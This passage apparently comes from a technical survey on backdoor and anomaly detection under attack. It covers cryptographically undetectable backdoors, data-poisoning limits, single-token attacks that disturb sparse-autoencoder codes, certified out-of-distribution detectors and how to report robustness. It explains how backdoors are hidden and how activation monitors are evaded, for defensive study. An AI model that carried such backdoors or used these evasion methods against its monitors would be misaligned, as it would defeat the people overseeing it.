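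The defender also needs enough computing time. The optimal strategy takes exponential time, but any class that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation (a way to scramble programs) exist. The attacker scrambles the function so that the defender can't tell whether its output on the trigger follows the normal rule or is a special case.

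Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If f reaches a leaf after k questions on the trigger and f* after k*, then at least a share 2^−(k + k*) of random inputs follow both paths. The two functions disagree on all of these inputs, so:

k + k* ≥ log₂(1/ε)

A rare backdoor therefore needs a long path in at least one of the trees. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf more than 30 questions deep, so the original tree is unlikely to have a long path on the trigger. The defender can flag long paths, which requires no training and only one evaluation of the tree.

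Flagging long paths resembles flagging unusual activations, but this approach can fail for other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that a single input triggers. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor.

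These theorems cover the best and worst cases for whole classes of functions, so they don't determine whether a particular language model is defensible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, although a trained network might be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a model that misbehaves strategically need not have a random trigger. Defences that train a new model may then fail, because similar training produced the misbehaviour.

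### Undetectable backdoors

The defender in the game sees a suspect input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding a backdoor without such an input can be impossible in practice.

The first construction adds a check for a digital signature to any classifier. The attacker uses a secret key to alter an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

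The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Therefore, spectral methods like the one Tran and colleagues used can't detect it.

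Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second construction as a proof of concept. Practitioners usually train all of a network's weights, and it is unknown whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

Neither construction guarantees that a triggered input produces normal activations. In the second, the trigger flips the sign of every hidden feature, which an activation monitor might detect. The theorems therefore rule out certain audits of the model, but not all monitoring while it runs.

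Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

An attacker who can only poison training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker can install such a backdoor only if the model learns, during training, the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too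 hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. The attacker's model followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. Under a hard rule based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

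The defender's main difficulty is getting examples of triggers. When the rule required several secret strings to appear together, an existing method could recover enough information from the backdoored model with up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The result concerns learning the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a detector fitted only to trusted activations will flag a trigger.

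### Small changes to the input

An attacker who controls only the prompt may still be able to change the detector's input. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how much SAE codes change when an attacker replaces or adds a single token. For Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, it compares the sets of most active features before and after the change.

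In the main experiment, the most effective single-token changes left only 20% to 30% of the original features in the set. When the attacker tried to imitate an unrelated text, changing one token could nearly double the number of features shared with that text. In one version of the test, the original texts were harmful requests and the targets were harmless prompts. Such changes could be a problem for detectors like SAID, which compare a new code with normal ones.

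Harmless changes had a smaller but substantial effect. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73%, so a detector that compares active features could raise false alarms when only the wording changes. The texts were only 5 to 30 tokens long, and one token would probably matter less in a longer prompt.

The model's own activations seemed to change less than the SAE codes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to recognise features of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of texts these classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. However, the attacks targeted the SAE codes, so an attack aimed at the classifiers might do more damage. The study also didn't measure reconstruction error, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could keep it low.

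### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can beat it in a specified way. Most research on certified detectors concerns image classifiers that use their own confidence as the score, where high confidence means the image looks normal. The attacker slightly alters an unfamiliar image to raise the confidence.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation to limit how far the confidence can rise. The method replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range at every layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Training then lowers the highest possible confidence around each unfamiliar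 image.

For one photograph of a chimpanzee, changing every pixel by up to 1% of its full range provably could not raise the classifier's confidence above 22.7%. The lowest possible confidence was 10%, because the classifier had ten categories.

The guarantee came at the cost of accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, reduced this cost by training a small certified detector alongside an ordinary classifier. If the detector gives a probability p that an image is normal and there are K categories, the combined model assigns each category the probability:

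p × (classifier's probability) + (1 − p)/K

The confidence can't exceed p + (1 − p)/K, so only the small detector needs a proof. The detector's design also makes the confidence fall towards 1/K in almost every direction far from the training data, so extreme inputs don't look normal.

In the table, small colour photographs are the normal data and house numbers are the anomalies. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit on the AUROC under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 1%.

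| Model | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, tested attacks | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues' method | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| Meinke and colleagues' method | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The ordinary classifier went from detecting anomalies well to detecting almost none. The combined model kept its accuracy, but the detection it guarantees is barely better than chance. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method can guarantee a useful detection rate under attack at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Their proof covers only altered anomalies, so an attacker could still alter normal images to cause false alarms.

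Guarantees also depend on how much an attacker can change the input. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that certified detectors still did worse than models trained on attacked examples when each pixel could change by about 3%, a common limit in this research.

Another approach adds random noise to the input. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to clean up the noisy images before classifying them. This gives guarantees for any classifier without retraining it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) computes the anomaly score on many noisy copies and uses both the median and the spread of those scores. The method's AUROC under attack was up to 0.40 higher than that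 of earlier methods, but it has no proven guarantees, and more noise made detection worse on unaltered images.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove that their detector rejects every small alteration that changes a classifier's answer. The proof uses the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest outputs. If alterations within the attacker's size limit can change the margin by at most M, an altered image that has switched category must have a margin of at most M. The detector rejects every image with a margin of M or less, so it stops every successful attack within the limit.

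Many normal images also have small margins. On one standard classifier, a version of the detector had a false-alarm rate of 93.6%. Training the classifier on attacked examples cut this to 32.2% while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The exact value of M is hard to compute for most networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each image. In their main test on a standard classifier, the detectors rejected every attack within the limit, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

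These guarantees would be hard to transfer to language models. A limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for text, where an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. Backdoor triggers can also be entire phrases or facts about the user rather than small alterations. No one appears to have published a certified detector for language-model activations.

### Reporting results under attack

A report on a detector should state what the attacker controls, what they know about the detector and how many attempts they get. If the detector catches 90% of attempts and an attacker makes 22 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. If the operator blocks the attacker after the first alarm, the chance of getting through depends mostly on the first try, which succeeds 10% of the time.

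The attack used for testing should target the detector's final score. Meinke and colleagues tested two published defences with better-suited attacks and found both much less robust than reported. Keenan and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.365 for a VAE, 0.660 for Mahalanobis distance and 1.000 for functional attribution on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors. That training didn't target functional attribution, so the perfect score is not evidence that the method would withstand an attack designed against it.

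The detection rate and the false-alarm rate should be measured at the same threshold, because either one can look good by itself. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector with a certified limit on false alarms. The attacker moved each anomaly part of the way towards its nearest normal example.

| Distance moved | False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
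| None | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The false alarm rate stayed within its limit throughout, even as the detector came to miss almost all the anomalies. The attack changed the anomalies' features directly, whereas a real attacker would have to find inputs that produce those features. For a certified detector, the report should also give the share of attacks that the proof covers, as Zhang and colleagues do.
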